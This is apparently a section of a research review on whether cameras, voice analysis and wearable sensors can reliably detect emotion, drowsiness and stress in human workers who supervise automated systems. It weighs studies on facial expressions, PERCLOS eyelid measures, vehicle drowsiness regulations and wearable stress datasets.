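Some psychologists think this reading of the evidence is too pessimistic. Their dispute centres on a set of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, by Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021). *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* concluded that the same six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. Counting only complete expressions coded with FACS, emotion and expression occurred together in an average of about 13 in every 100 emotional episodes. The figure rose to about 23 when partial expressions and other coding systems were included. The intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.30. The links were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

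In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the link is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology. When they ranked it against the results of earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology, it beat 76% of them.

Witkower and colleagues also objected to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's choices about which studies to count. The meta-analyses left out studies that followed the same person through different emotions, and the main analysis of happiness left out studies of "amusement". Witkower and colleagues argued that the effects were already large and would be larger with a more comprehensive set of studies. In their view, the meta-analyses provide robust evidence that emotions reliably co-occur with their predicted facial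 signals.

Both sides can be right, because "reliably" can mean two things. Most human behaviour has many causes, so a single factor rarely predicts much of it, and a correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding. It is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected. But a supervisor wants to know what one person feels at one moment. Squaring the correlation gives 0.09, so differences in expression account for about 9% of the differences in reported feeling. If both measures follow a bell curve, a supervisor who compares two overseers and guesses that the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling will be right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

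The objection about following the same person matters for monitoring because some people have livelier faces than others, and comparing them confuses expressiveness with feeling. A system that learns one person's habits, as the Lincoln Laboratory researchers proposed, could avoid some of this confusion. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis matches, found correlations within the same player of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. With correlations of that size, the supervisor's guess about two moments in one person's day would be right roughly seven times in ten. But tennis players are free to shout after losing a point, while controllers talking to pilots are expected to stay calm.

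Learners using a computer tutor are closer to overseers, since they also sit at a screen and concentrate. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, facial-expression software agreed with learners' self-reports 75.6% of the time after researchers grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration. Agreement ranged from 84% for happiness to 7% for surprise. A high overall percentage can be misleading because, if most learners report the same feeling most of the time, software that always gives that answer will also agree with them most of the time.

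### The case for richer models of expression

Looking for a fixed expression for each of six emotions may be too crude a test of what faces can show. When the 2019 review came out, the psychologists Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy argued in the same journal that researchers should measure many more emotions and include the voice, body and head as well as the face.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) later provided the strongest evidence for this approach. Several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, which sells a facial-expression model. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos that included births, accidents and practical jokes. Participants chose from 34 emotions to describe how each video made them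 feel. Human raters and a neural network separately labelled their expressions, and a statistical model used those labels to predict the reported feelings.

Using the richer approach, the researchers found that expressions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling, including awkwardness, confusion and boredom, rather than just six. When they averaged everyone's reactions to each video, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a model trained on all the countries together, the correlation exceeded 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise.

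With a recording of only one person, the correlation dropped to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Even these figures are for predicting what the average viewer felt about the video, not what the person on camera felt. People reacted so differently that one American's recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American's expression. By the researchers' formula, averaging 15 people would raise that to about 72%.

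A company could make good use of group averages. If it recorded fifteen controllers responding to a new alert, it might learn that the alert confuses people and redesign it. But it would still not know whether a particular controller was confused at a given moment.

The study probably also overstates how well the technology works, because the researchers asked participants to use their faces expressively. They added this instruction after some people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. An overseer who knows that her employer is analysing her face may well do the same.

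Cultural differences also caused problems, though a simple correction removed most of them. A model trained on American expressions was useless in Japan, with a correlation of 0.01. When the researchers adjusted for how intensely people in each country tend to move their faces, the correlation rose to 0.67. They take this as evidence that expressions have largely the same meanings across cultures. But they also write that their findings do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of a person's emotional state, so they agree with Barrett and colleagues on the point that matters most for monitoring.

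### Testing software against people's own reports

More recent tests compare the software's scores with what people on camera said they felt. Choi and colleagues showed joyful, frightening and sad clips to 148 Korean adults, who watched alone and later rated their feelings. The correlation between the software's scores and those ratings was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, and the figure for sadness was too small to distinguish from zero. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a supervisor using the joy scores would pick the happier of two people about 65% of the time. The volunteers' faces hardly moved when they felt sad, even though they rated their sadness above 7 on average, on a scale that went up to 9.

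People's faces seem to move more when they talk to someone, without showing more accurately what they feel. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes an experiment in which people spoke on video calls in conditions designed to make them angry, joyful or sad. They reported clearly different feelings, but the anger and sadness measured in their faces did not differ between the conditions. Their faces also showed about as much joy when they were angry as when they were joyful. Perhaps they were smiling to be polite.

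The voice might seem more promising, especially for controllers, who talk all day. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that observers had labelled, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. One model used the sound of the voice, and another used only a transcript. Their measure of agreement works like a correlation, but also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

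| What the model estimated | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Calm to excited, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Negative to positive, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Negative to positive, from the transcript | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The observers had labelled short segments while the speakers rated whole monologues, and this mismatch may account for some of the drop. But a model's activation estimates still did not match the speakers' ratings after being averaged over each monologue. The human observers' activation labels also showed no agreement with the speakers' ratings. Activation is the scale closest to what a supervisor worried about an agitated controller would want to measure.

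The models did much better on acted conversations from IEMOCAP, where the voice model's agreement with speakers' own activation ratings was 0.53. But those speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they were partly judging themselves as an observer would.

Large language models did not close the gap. The open model gpt-oss-20B, working from transcripts, scored 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for activation on the monologues. Agreement on valence reached 0.8 when people talked about something of great personal importance to them, but was close to zero when the content mattered little to them. The same model had also judged how personal each monologue was, so some of this pattern may come from it picking out monologues whose words made the feeling obvious. Either way, the result is discouraging for monitoring at work, because a controller clearing an aircraft to descend gives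 a language model much less to work with than someone describing a divorce.

It is also unclear how much systems that receive audio use the sound. In *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark that includes emotion detection in dialogue, the best score on the dialogue test, 0.57, came from a system that transcribed the speech and discarded the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the audio, scored 0.47. Bland wording can also mislead a model. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on speech labelled as angry. From the audio alone, it classified 31% of the clips as angry and 32% as neutral. When it also had the transcript, it classified 26% as angry and 46% as neutral. Newer models may well make more use of tone. That would bring them closer to human listeners, but the listeners in the monologue study couldn't tell how activated the speakers felt.

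What someone is looking at may be a better guide to their feelings than their face. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) reports how well vision-language models predicted people's emotional ratings of pictures from the pictures alone. Across five models, the correlation averaged 0.93 for fear, 0.91 for disgust and 0.73 for anger. The models predicted how strongly a picture tends to affect people, not what a particular viewer felt. But an employer trying to tell when controllers are likely to be under strain could start with a record of the traffic on their screens, without pointing a camera at anyone.

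## Can a system tell when an overseer is too tired?

Sleepiness is the easiest to detect of the conditions an employer might want to monitor. A sleepy person's eyelids droop and close slowly, which a camera can record without interrupting anyone. Researchers can also test a detector against measurements of how badly sleepiness affects a person's reactions, instead of relying only on the person's own account. They have no comparable measure for anger or anxiety. Decades of work on sleepy drivers have produced detectors that can often identify when someone is close to falling asleep. These detectors are much worse at catching milder sleepiness, and there is little evidence about how well they work on people who supervise a machine from a screen.

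### Asking, testing and watching

Sleep researchers have no single adequate measure of sleepiness, as Abe explains in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (2023). They ask people how sleepy they feel, test their performance, or record physical signs of sleepiness.

The usual way to ask people how sleepy they are is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which they rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At 7 they are sleepy but can stay awake without effort, and at 8 staying awake takes some effort. The scale takes seconds to use, but it depends on people noticing how sleepy they are and admitting it.

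The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) doesn't depend on honesty in the same way. A signal appears at irregular intervals, usually for ten minutes, and the person presses a button as soon as they see it. Rested people respond in about a quarter of a second. Sleepy people have more lapses, usually defined as responses that take longer than half a second or never come. But people can't take the test while doing their job. An air traffic controller, for example, can't look away from the traffic for ten minutes every hour.

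PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed, is meant to provide similar information without interrupting the work. Wierwille and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to detect drowsy drivers.

Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, or 600 a minute, of an overseer whose eyes are normally open by 10 millimetres. Her eyes are more than 80% closed when the opening is under 2 millimetres. In one minute she blinks normally 15 times, and each blink produces two images with her eyes that far closed, or 30 in all. Her eyelids also sink slowly three times and stay down for 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, which adds 45 images. Her PERCLOS for that minute is 45 ÷ 600, or 7.5%, if the software ignores normal blinks, and 75 ÷ 600, or 12.5%, if it counts them.

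Abe found that when measuring eye closure, some researchers exclude blinks shorter than a quarter of a second, others exclude anything shorter than half a second, and others exclude nothing. Some treat an eye as closed when it is 70% or 75% shut, or when the software can't find the pupil. Cameras have taken from 2 to 120 images a second, and at 2 a second, software can't distinguish a blink from a slow closure. An employer therefore can't apply one study's alarm threshold to a different camera.

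PERCLOS also doesn't show how the closures are spread out. One closure of 4.5 seconds would give the same 7.5% as the three shorter ones, but it is more worrying in someone who has to respond to a collision warning.

### Eyelids and missed signals

PERCLOS became famous through a small 1998 study in which Dinges and colleagues kept ten healthy adults aged 21 to 35 awake for 42 hours and filmed their eyes while they did the PVT. Of the measures compared, which included EEG and blinks, PERCLOS most closely followed both the number of lapses and the total time lost to them.

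PERCLOS also tracks lapses in tests that use sounds, so it isn't just picking up people who miss a light because their eyes are shut. Brain scans of sleep-deprived people also link slow eyelid closures to changes in the networks involved in attention. The closures seem to be a sign that the person is drifting off, which is what a detector has to pick up.

Later laboratory studies mostly agreed. Chua and colleagues kept 24 adults awake for 40 hours and measured how well each signal picked out periods when lapses had risen by more than 25%, 50% or 75%. PERCLOS had the highest AUC, although one measure based on heart rate variability did about as well at two of the three levels. Abe's group let nine adults sleep only four hours, then had them respond to a light every few seconds. PERCLOS was again the best at picking out periods with missed responses. Abe's comparison of these studies lists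 the best measure in each but not the AUCs, so it doesn't show how much better that measure was.

PERCLOS was not always the best indicator of lapses. Several studies used Optalert, a commercial system that tracks the eyelids with infrared light and reports a closely related figure, the percentage of time the eyes are closed. In one of these studies, the best indicator was a score that combines several features of eyelid movement, and in another it was the speed of blinks. The evidence for eye measures in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

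PERCLOS is also consistent within a person. Twelve adults stayed awake for 26 hours on two occasions, and their PERCLOS readings matched between visits more closely than their EEG, heart rate, blink rate, self-ratings or PVT results did. This supports the Lincoln Laboratory researchers' plan to compare each person with their own baseline, at least for sleepiness.

### The tired people it misses

In most of these experiments, people had been awake all night. Overseers are more likely to start work after a short night, and the evidence on short nights is mixed. Caponecchia and Williamson had 41 adults use a driving simulator after losing zero, two or four hours of sleep, and PERCLOS did not change. Two smaller experiments, including the one by Abe's group, found a rise after a night with four hours of sleep. In another simulator study, PERCLOS was only weakly related to how much drivers wandered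 in their lane when they were mildly or moderately tired.

PERCLOS can also fail to detect clear impairment. Cai and colleagues had people drive around a closed track for two hours, once after a normal night and once after 29 hours awake. PERCLOS rose after the sleepless night in the 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 but not in the 17 drivers aged 50 to 65, even though the older drivers' steering got worse. Abe suggests that the older drivers may have become inattentive or distracted instead of starting to fall asleep. Many experienced radiologists and control room supervisors are in this age group, so an employer relying on PERCLOS could wrongly conclude that its most senior staff don't get tired.

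Some failures come from the equipment. Jackson and colleagues used two systems to test 22 young adults after a sleepless night. A camera-based PERCLOS device detected no change, while the Optalert system showed that their eyes were closed for more of the time. The camera took only three images a second and worked over a limited range of gaze directions. Other cameras have trouble with glasses, reflections and head movements.

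Detection can also come too late. PERCLOS is less accurate over shorter periods, but measuring for longer delays the alarm. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* (2025) notes that most methods generally detect drowsiness only once a driver's arousal has dropped markedly, when the eyelids are closing or the head is drooping. A driver can still pull over at that point, but an air traffic controller with eight aircraft in her sector needs to hand them over while she is alert enough to explain what each one is doing.

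### From the road to the screen

The experiment that most resembles supervising AI is also the most discouraging. McKinley and colleagues tested ten adults from their 14th hour awake to their 28th. In one task, participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to enemy targets that suddenly appeared. In the other, they operated an unmanned aircraft. Their performance worsened over time, but PERCLOS did not change in either task. In the target task, reaction times were more closely related to how irregularly participants' pupils moved than to PERCLOS.

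Overseeing AI is more like operating a drone than driving a car. A driver mostly looks at the road ahead and makes constant small corrections, so a lapse soon affects the car's path. A drone operator searches a display for the few things that matter and may have little to do until a decision is suddenly needed. Controllers and people supervising software agents often work in the same way. Their eyes move around the screen, which makes their eyelids harder to track, and looking down at a keyboard lowers their eyelids even when they are fully alert. They can also miss something important while their eyes are wide open.

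Still, the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because PERCLOS also failed to rise when the same ten people did the PVT, which contradicts most other studies. McKinley and colleagues blamed highly variable readings, so the problem may have been the device rather than the task. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with a better camera to find out.

Drivers of cars that steer themselves are another comparison, because they are supervising a machine. In a simulator study of 89 drivers, PERCLOS was higher when the car was driving itself than when people drove, and the difference was greater when they were short of sleep. On a real motorway, PERCLOS rose at night, but automation didn't raise it during the day. Abe suggests that real danger may keep people from getting drowsy when they have little to do. If so, simulators may exaggerate how sleepy overseers become when mistakes have immediate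 consequences, as in air traffic control, but someone approving routine software changes faces no comparable danger.

Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary laptop camera to film 67 air traffic controllers doing a simple reaction task at different times of day. Among 32 controllers at a terminal control unit, PERCLOS (the proportion of time the eyes are mostly closed) was higher in the evening and at night than during the day. Among 35 at another type of unit, it did not differ. A laptop camera can therefore pick up the effects of the body clock in at least some controllers. But the study did not film them directing aircraft, and it compared PERCLOS with the time of day rather than with mistakes at work.

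*Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring of air traffic controllers and aircrew had reached testing but not everyday use. It proposes starting with volunteers playing simple air traffic games, then moving to realistic simulators, and only then to controllers on duty. This is partly because, in a two-week experiment in a mock lunar base, even researchers who were taking part failed to fill in short reports on their own condition regularly. A system that relies on overseers rating themselves every hour would therefore probably have many gaps.

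The same team is studying whether controllers' voices can reveal fatigue early. Analyzing voices avoids the problem of tracking moving eyes, but aviation radio has a narrow bandwidth and is prone to interference, and controllers have different accents. An employer could avoid the radio noise by recording at the controller's own microphone. Controllers' standard phrases might help, because software could compare how the same person says the same words at the start and end of a shift. The team has described the approach but has not yet reported how accurate it is.

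### What a car has to do to pass

Drowsiness warnings are already compulsory in European vehicles, so regulators have had to decide how well they must work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) has applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, lorries and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h.

The required systems work mainly from how someone drives. A sleepy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and the vehicle wanders more within its lane. Manufacturers can add bodily signals, but the system has to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. An equivalent system for overseers would have to use something like typing, mouse movements or the time they take to respond to alerts.

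To get a system approved, the manufacturer tests it on the road or in a simulator with at least ten people who did not help develop it. Once they begin to feel sleepy, they rate themselves on the KSS about every five minutes, and the system has to warn them by the time they reach 8. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is at least 7. The manufacturer can replace the KSS with another measure, such as PERCLOS, if it shows that the two are equivalent. This means that some studies can use PERCLOS as the ground truth for sleepiness even though others use it as the detector being tested.

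The pass mark is low. On average, the system has to catch more than 40% of participants' drowsy episodes, or more than 35% in a test on an open road. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for this detection rate is above 20%. If ten people each had one drowsy episode, a system would pass by warning five of them in a simulator or four on an open road.

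The regulation requires manufacturers to design the system to "avoid or minimise" errors, but it sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The annex defines a false positive, but none of its pass criteria depend on how many there are. Manufacturers can also exclude from the results anyone who never became drowsy enough to produce either a correct warning or a miss, even though these people would best show how often the system disturbs alert drivers. In principle, a system that sounded every five minutes whatever the driver did would achieve 100% sensitivity, although the authorities could still reject it under the general requirement to minimise errors.

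The Commission justifies the low bar by pointing to the "relative immaturity of existing technologies" and the way drowsiness varies between people. That is a reasonable compromise for a car, because a false alarm only irritates the driver for a moment, a driver who gets no warning is hardly worse off than one without the system, and drivers can switch the warnings off. Passing the test shows that a system can be a useful reminder, but not that it can determine whether someone is fit to work.

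Other regulators have largely followed the EU. In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards voted 35 to 0 to adopt a regulation that builds on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. The forum's working group is preparing a revised version and plans to submit it for adoption in October 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG*. India's version, ICAT's *AIS 184* (2026), repeats the Commission's reasoning about immature technology almost word for word.

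Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, awards up to 2 of its 25 driver-monitoring points to systems that detect drowsiness once the driver's KSS rating goes above 7 (*Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026). It separately scores the detection of microsleep (eyes closed for one to two seconds) and sleep (three seconds or more), which are more obvious than drowsiness. To earn points, manufacturers have to show that their systems work for drivers from their teens to 80, for all skin tones, for narrow and wide eyes, and for people wearing face masks.

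Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests what manufacturers should aim for, although the values are not pass marks:

| State of the driver | Share detected | False alerts per hour | One false alert every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | 40% | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Asleep | 40% | 0.005 | 200 hours |
| Unresponsive | 60% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

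The suggested false-alert rate is 50 times higher for drowsiness than for microsleeps. A system can easily check whether someone's eyes were shut for two seconds, but it has to infer drowsiness, which is a matter of degree, from weaker signs. At one false drowsiness alert every two hours, an overseer would get about four in an eight-hour shift.

Even the stricter targets are hard to verify. The guidance suggests recording between 60 and 200 hours of ordinary driving to count false alerts. A system that exactly met the target for sleep would average at most one false alert in that time, so recording none would be weak evidence that a system meets the target.

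Testing laboratories have a similar difficulty with drowsiness, because test drivers can't make themselves drowsy on demand. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), they can check the microsleep warning by closing their eyes for a few seconds, but for drowsiness Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence. Its test drivers also take each car onto public roads and note any drowsiness alerts that sound while they feel alert. Euro NCAP can withhold points if the alerts are bad enough to put drivers off, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep false alarms down.

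### New faces and real workplaces

Many published detectors appear to do far better than 40%. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection* (2026), a systematic review, reports that systems combining several kinds of signal have exceeded 95% accuracy in some experiments. One method based on slow eye movements, recorded with electrodes, reached 99.89% under controlled conditions. But the review also reports that visual measures can lose more than 40% of their performance in low light or when something covers part of the face. Radiologists read scans in dim rooms, and control rooms are often dim at night.

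A model can also achieve high accuracy because it is tested on people who were in its training data. Suppose researchers film 20 volunteers when they are rested and again when they are drowsy, then randomly divide the images into a training set and a test set. The training set now includes every volunteer in both states. The model might learn that one man is drowsy whenever he is wearing the grey jumper from his second session. It could then score very well without learning anything about sleepiness, and would be no use for a controller who had just joined the team.

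A fairer test uses people who were not in the training data, which researchers call subject-independent testing. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2026) applies this idea to systems that watch the eyes. Abe describes an earlier study in which McDonald and colleagues trained a model on 65 drivers and tested it on seven others. The model used steering, pedal movements, speed and acceleration, and it detected drowsiness-related lane departures better than PERCLOS did. Seven drivers are too few to show how well the model would work in general, but the result suggests that how someone does a job can sometimes be a better sign of drowsiness than their eyelids.

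Studies outside the laboratory have had mixed results. When 27 nurses drove to and from night shifts, their eyes were closed for more of the time on the way home. When 16 night-shift workers drove around a closed track, the same measure did not differ between drives after work and drives after a night's sleep. In a two-week study of night workers, PERCLOS (the share of time the eyes are closed) and blink duration before a drive were the best predictors of microsleeps during it, so a camera could also help check people before a shift.

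In the most encouraging field study, Dinges and colleagues gave professional truck drivers on real roads feedback on their lane keeping, PERCLOS and PVT results. With the feedback, the drivers did better at night and slept longer on their days off. The researchers gave all the feedback together, so the benefit can't be credited to PERCLOS alone. But the drivers acted on the information themselves, without anyone taking them off the road. A control room could try showing controllers their own readings and leaving them to ask for a break.

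The question is still open even for vehicles, which have had by far the most research. TRL, a British transport research company, reviewed the technology for the government agency that oversees commercial vehicles. Its *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* recommends further studies to help develop standards, and lists work on how to validate the systems' real-world effectiveness as something to follow.

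### Tired but wide awake

None of this helps much with a reviewer who slept well and has spent three hours reading an AI agent's code. She isn't falling asleep, so her eyelids may show no sign of fatigue. Abe warns that PERCLOS alone may not be sensitive enough to detect problems such as inattention and distraction.

PERCLOS rises the longer people work on a task. In the PVT, this rise was steepest when people had been awake for 20 to 34 hours, and on real roads it was steepest at night, which suggests that a dull task mostly brings out sleepiness that is already there. One experiment suggests that PERCLOS may also track mental fatigue, since the rise was also pronounced when people had to work harder to find a target that could appear in any of five places. A reviewer looking for a flaw in a program is doing a somewhat similar task, but a result from a single search task is far from a working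 detector.

Researchers also lack a good ground truth for mental fatigue. The PVT tests only simple reactions, and the KSS asks about sleepiness, which a mentally tired reviewer may not feel. Asking about mental fatigue directly can also miss it because, as Grzeszczuk and colleagues note, it can build up without the person noticing.

Some studies avoid this problem by using time on the task as the label, so that the first hour counts as "fresh" and the third as "fatigued". A model trained this way might learn to detect fatigue, but it might also learn to detect other changes that come with time, such as slouching, boredom or familiarity with the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, a detector that treated falling bodily arousal as fatigue would have raised more alarms as participants' reviewing improved.

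An employer can already check how long reviewers have been working and when they last had a break. These are crude measures of mental fatigue, since some people tire sooner than others, but they cost almost nothing to collect and need no camera. A fatigue detector would be worth installing only if it predicted missed errors better than these measures do.

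## Can a system tell when an overseer is stressed or overloaded?

Someone's working hours give a rough idea of how tired they might be, but are little help in detecting stress or overload, which can begin within minutes. An air traffic controller who was comfortable at 9:00 can have too many aircraft to handle by 9:10. Sensors on the body respond fast enough to follow such changes. They are good at detecting that something has roused a person but much worse at identifying what, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular person is stressed. They are somewhat more promising for measuring mental workload, although the best results come from short, carefully controlled experiments.

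### What the sensors pick up

Heart rate variability is a common measure of stress. A healthy heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows when they breathe out. When the person is stressed, the nerves that produce this variation become less active and the heartbeat becomes more even.

Suppose the gaps between a resting radiologist's heartbeats are 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The changes from one gap to the next are 50, 60 and 50 milliseconds. The square root of the average of their squares is about 54 milliseconds, a standard measure called RMSSD. If a difficult case changes the gaps to 700, 705, 698 and 704 milliseconds, her RMSSD drops to about 6. Real systems use many more beats. But standing up or climbing stairs can also lower RMSSD, and coffee can affect it. Talking changes it by altering breathing, which is a problem with controllers, who talk for much of their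 shift.

Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current between two electrodes, often on the fingers. Sweat makes skin conduct better, and the nerves that prepare the body for action also control the sweat glands. A sudden alert can therefore raise the reading within a few seconds, but so can a cough, and a hot room keeps it high for as long as the person stays there.

Pupils widen when people concentrate hard, but they respond far more to light. So a radiologist's pupils shrink when she switches from a dark scan to a white page of notes, however hard she is thinking.

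Researchers separate EEG signals by frequency. As a task gets harder, theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles a second) tend to weaken. Blinks and jaw movements also produce electrical signals, which software has to remove without removing the brain activity.

An employer could control some of these influences by keeping the room cool and the lighting steady. It would be much harder to control for excitement, which can change a person's heartbeat, sweat and pupils much as fear does.

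### Does each emotion have its own bodily signature?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether emotions such as anger, fear and sadness each produce a distinctive pattern of heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The classical view is that they do. A rival view holds that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands, so a person who shouts in anger will show a different pattern from one who freezes.

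*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested both views by pooling 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. The studies had used films, memories, insults and similar methods to make people feel angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad. One of the paper's senior researchers was Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading advocate of the rival view.

The emotions affected people's bodies, but none of the average changes was specific to one emotion. Brief rises in skin conductance, for example, increased by 0.45 standard deviations in anger and sadness, 0.48 in disgust, 0.50 in happiness and 0.61 in fear. Results for the same emotion also varied widely. In fear, 83% of the variation in the heart rate findings came from real differences between results rather than chance. People's systolic blood pressure rose by 0.32 standard deviations even when the material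 was supposed to be neutral.

A combination of measures might still reveal a signature that no single measure can, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the emotion, or the neutral condition, from all the bodily changes together. It was right 31.5% of the time. That is better than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among six categories, but almost the same as the 31.1% that a program would have scored by always answering "anger", which accounted for 75 of the 241 cases.

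Some defenders of the classical view reply that a film clip in a laboratory is too weak to produce a full emotion, and that the signatures would appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues found that the method used to provoke the emotion explained little of the variation, but they included only laboratory studies, so they can't rule out clearer signatures in someone who is really terrified. Their classifier was also a fairly weak test. It used study averages rather than recordings of individuals, and the researchers had to estimate missing values because most studies had recorded fewer than half of the bodily measures.

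Stress was not one of the emotions in this analysis, but a stress detector has the same difficulty. If a controller's heart rate and skin conductance both rise, she may be afraid that two aircraft are about to collide, annoyed with a colleague or pleased that she has solved a difficult problem. A device can reasonably report that she is physiologically aroused, but it needs further evidence to call this stress.

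### How a stress detector reaches 99.9%

Many published stress detectors nevertheless have high scores. Many rely on WESAD, a public dataset of 15 people aged 24 to 35 who wore sensors on the chest and wrist. They went through a neutral period, an amusing one, and a stressful one in which they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) reported up to 93% accuracy at distinguishing stress from the other two states, and up to 80% at distinguishing all three.

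The contrast between the conditions makes stress easier to detect than it would be at work. People giving a speech to strangers move and breathe differently from people sitting quietly. An overseer's stressful moments look much more like her ordinary ones, since she stays in the same chair and uses the same screen.

Scores rise further if the model has already seen the people it is tested on. Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, measured this effect by training the same kind of model on WESAD in two ways. In one test, they held out each person in turn and trained the model on the other 14. In the other, the model trained on the earlier part of everyone's data and was tested on the later part. The table gives its accuracy at telling neutral, stressed and amused apart:

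| Signal recorded at the chest | Person not in the training data | Person also in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (ECG) | 83.0% | 99.94% |
| Movement (best of three directions) | 80.0% | 99.83% |
| Skin conductance | 75.3% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69.0% | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 60.7% | 99.91% |
| Temperature | 55.0% | 99.93% |

Averaged over all eight channels, accuracy was 72% for new people and 99.9% for familiar ones.

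The near-perfect results in that column are hard to interpret as stress detection. Each judgement used one second of data, which covers only one or two heartbeats, too few to show heart rate variability. Body temperature changes slowly, so a model trained on a person's temperature early in their speech could label the rest of the speech correctly without having learned anything general about stress. Oliver and Dakshit warn that the gap between the columns is not purely a benefit of fitting the model to the person, because each person in WESAD took part in only one session.

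The results in the first column are also questionable, because a movement sensor, which detects motion and posture, did better on new people than skin conductance did. The model may have partly learned to tell someone giving a speech from someone sitting still.

It is reasonable to let a system learn about the person it will monitor. The Lincoln Laboratory researchers proposed this, and an employer could record each controller for a few days before switching on any alarms. But WESAD can't provide a fair test of this approach, which would require training the system on Monday's shift and testing it on Thursday's, after the controller has slept badly, drunk more coffee and put the sensor on slightly differently.

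Performance can also drop sharply on a different dataset. *DeepFeature* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to design the features it extracts from wearable signals. When tested on people it had not been trained on, the system averaged an AUC of 0.80 on the WESAD dataset but only 0.55, barely better than guessing, on the SEN dataset. Those were the best averages of any method in the comparison.

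Including exercise makes a stress-detection test more realistic, because exercise raises the heart rate without mental stress. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable* (2025) used a dataset that includes exercise, and reported 89% accuracy for distinguishing stress from rest and 82% when exercise was added as a third category. Some of the drop is expected, because three categories are harder to tell apart than two. The result is still encouraging, but when an overseer works at a desk, a system is more likely to confuse stress with excitement, talking or the effects of caffeine than with exercise.

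### Smartwatches and ordinary days

Researchers can use smartwatches to test stress measurement in daily life. Garmin's watches, for example, calculate a stress score from heart data throughout the day. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with what 781 students in the Netherlands reported about themselves. For three months, the students wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day, plus one more each Sunday, up to 352 surveys each.

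For most students, the watch's stress score had little or no relationship to how stressed they said they were. Tiredness had a somewhat clearer link to the watch's data, and sleep had a robust one. This pattern supports using sleep data for scheduling, as the Navy plans to do with smart rings, more than it supports giving supervisors live stress readings.

The students' answers are an imperfect measure of stress too, since "stressed" may mean worried about an exam to one student and rushed to another. Siepe and colleagues list both differences in meaning and measurement problems among the possible explanations. They also cite research in which wearable devices recorded stress-related arousal about as well as laboratory equipment, with some limitations. If so, better sensors alone won't solve the problem, because the main difficulty is inferring stress from arousal. One of the researchers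 told Leiden University (2025) that the watch's data is "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress." Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren’t That Good at Measuring Stress* adds the researchers' point that a watch may register stress when its wearer is only excited.

Turning heart data into a single score may discard useful information. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), the Garmin score only marginally helped predict how stressed people felt. Of the bodily measures, heart rate was the most strongly associated with felt stress. People's responses also depended on their sex and their usual heart rate variability, which is another reason not to apply one threshold to everyone.

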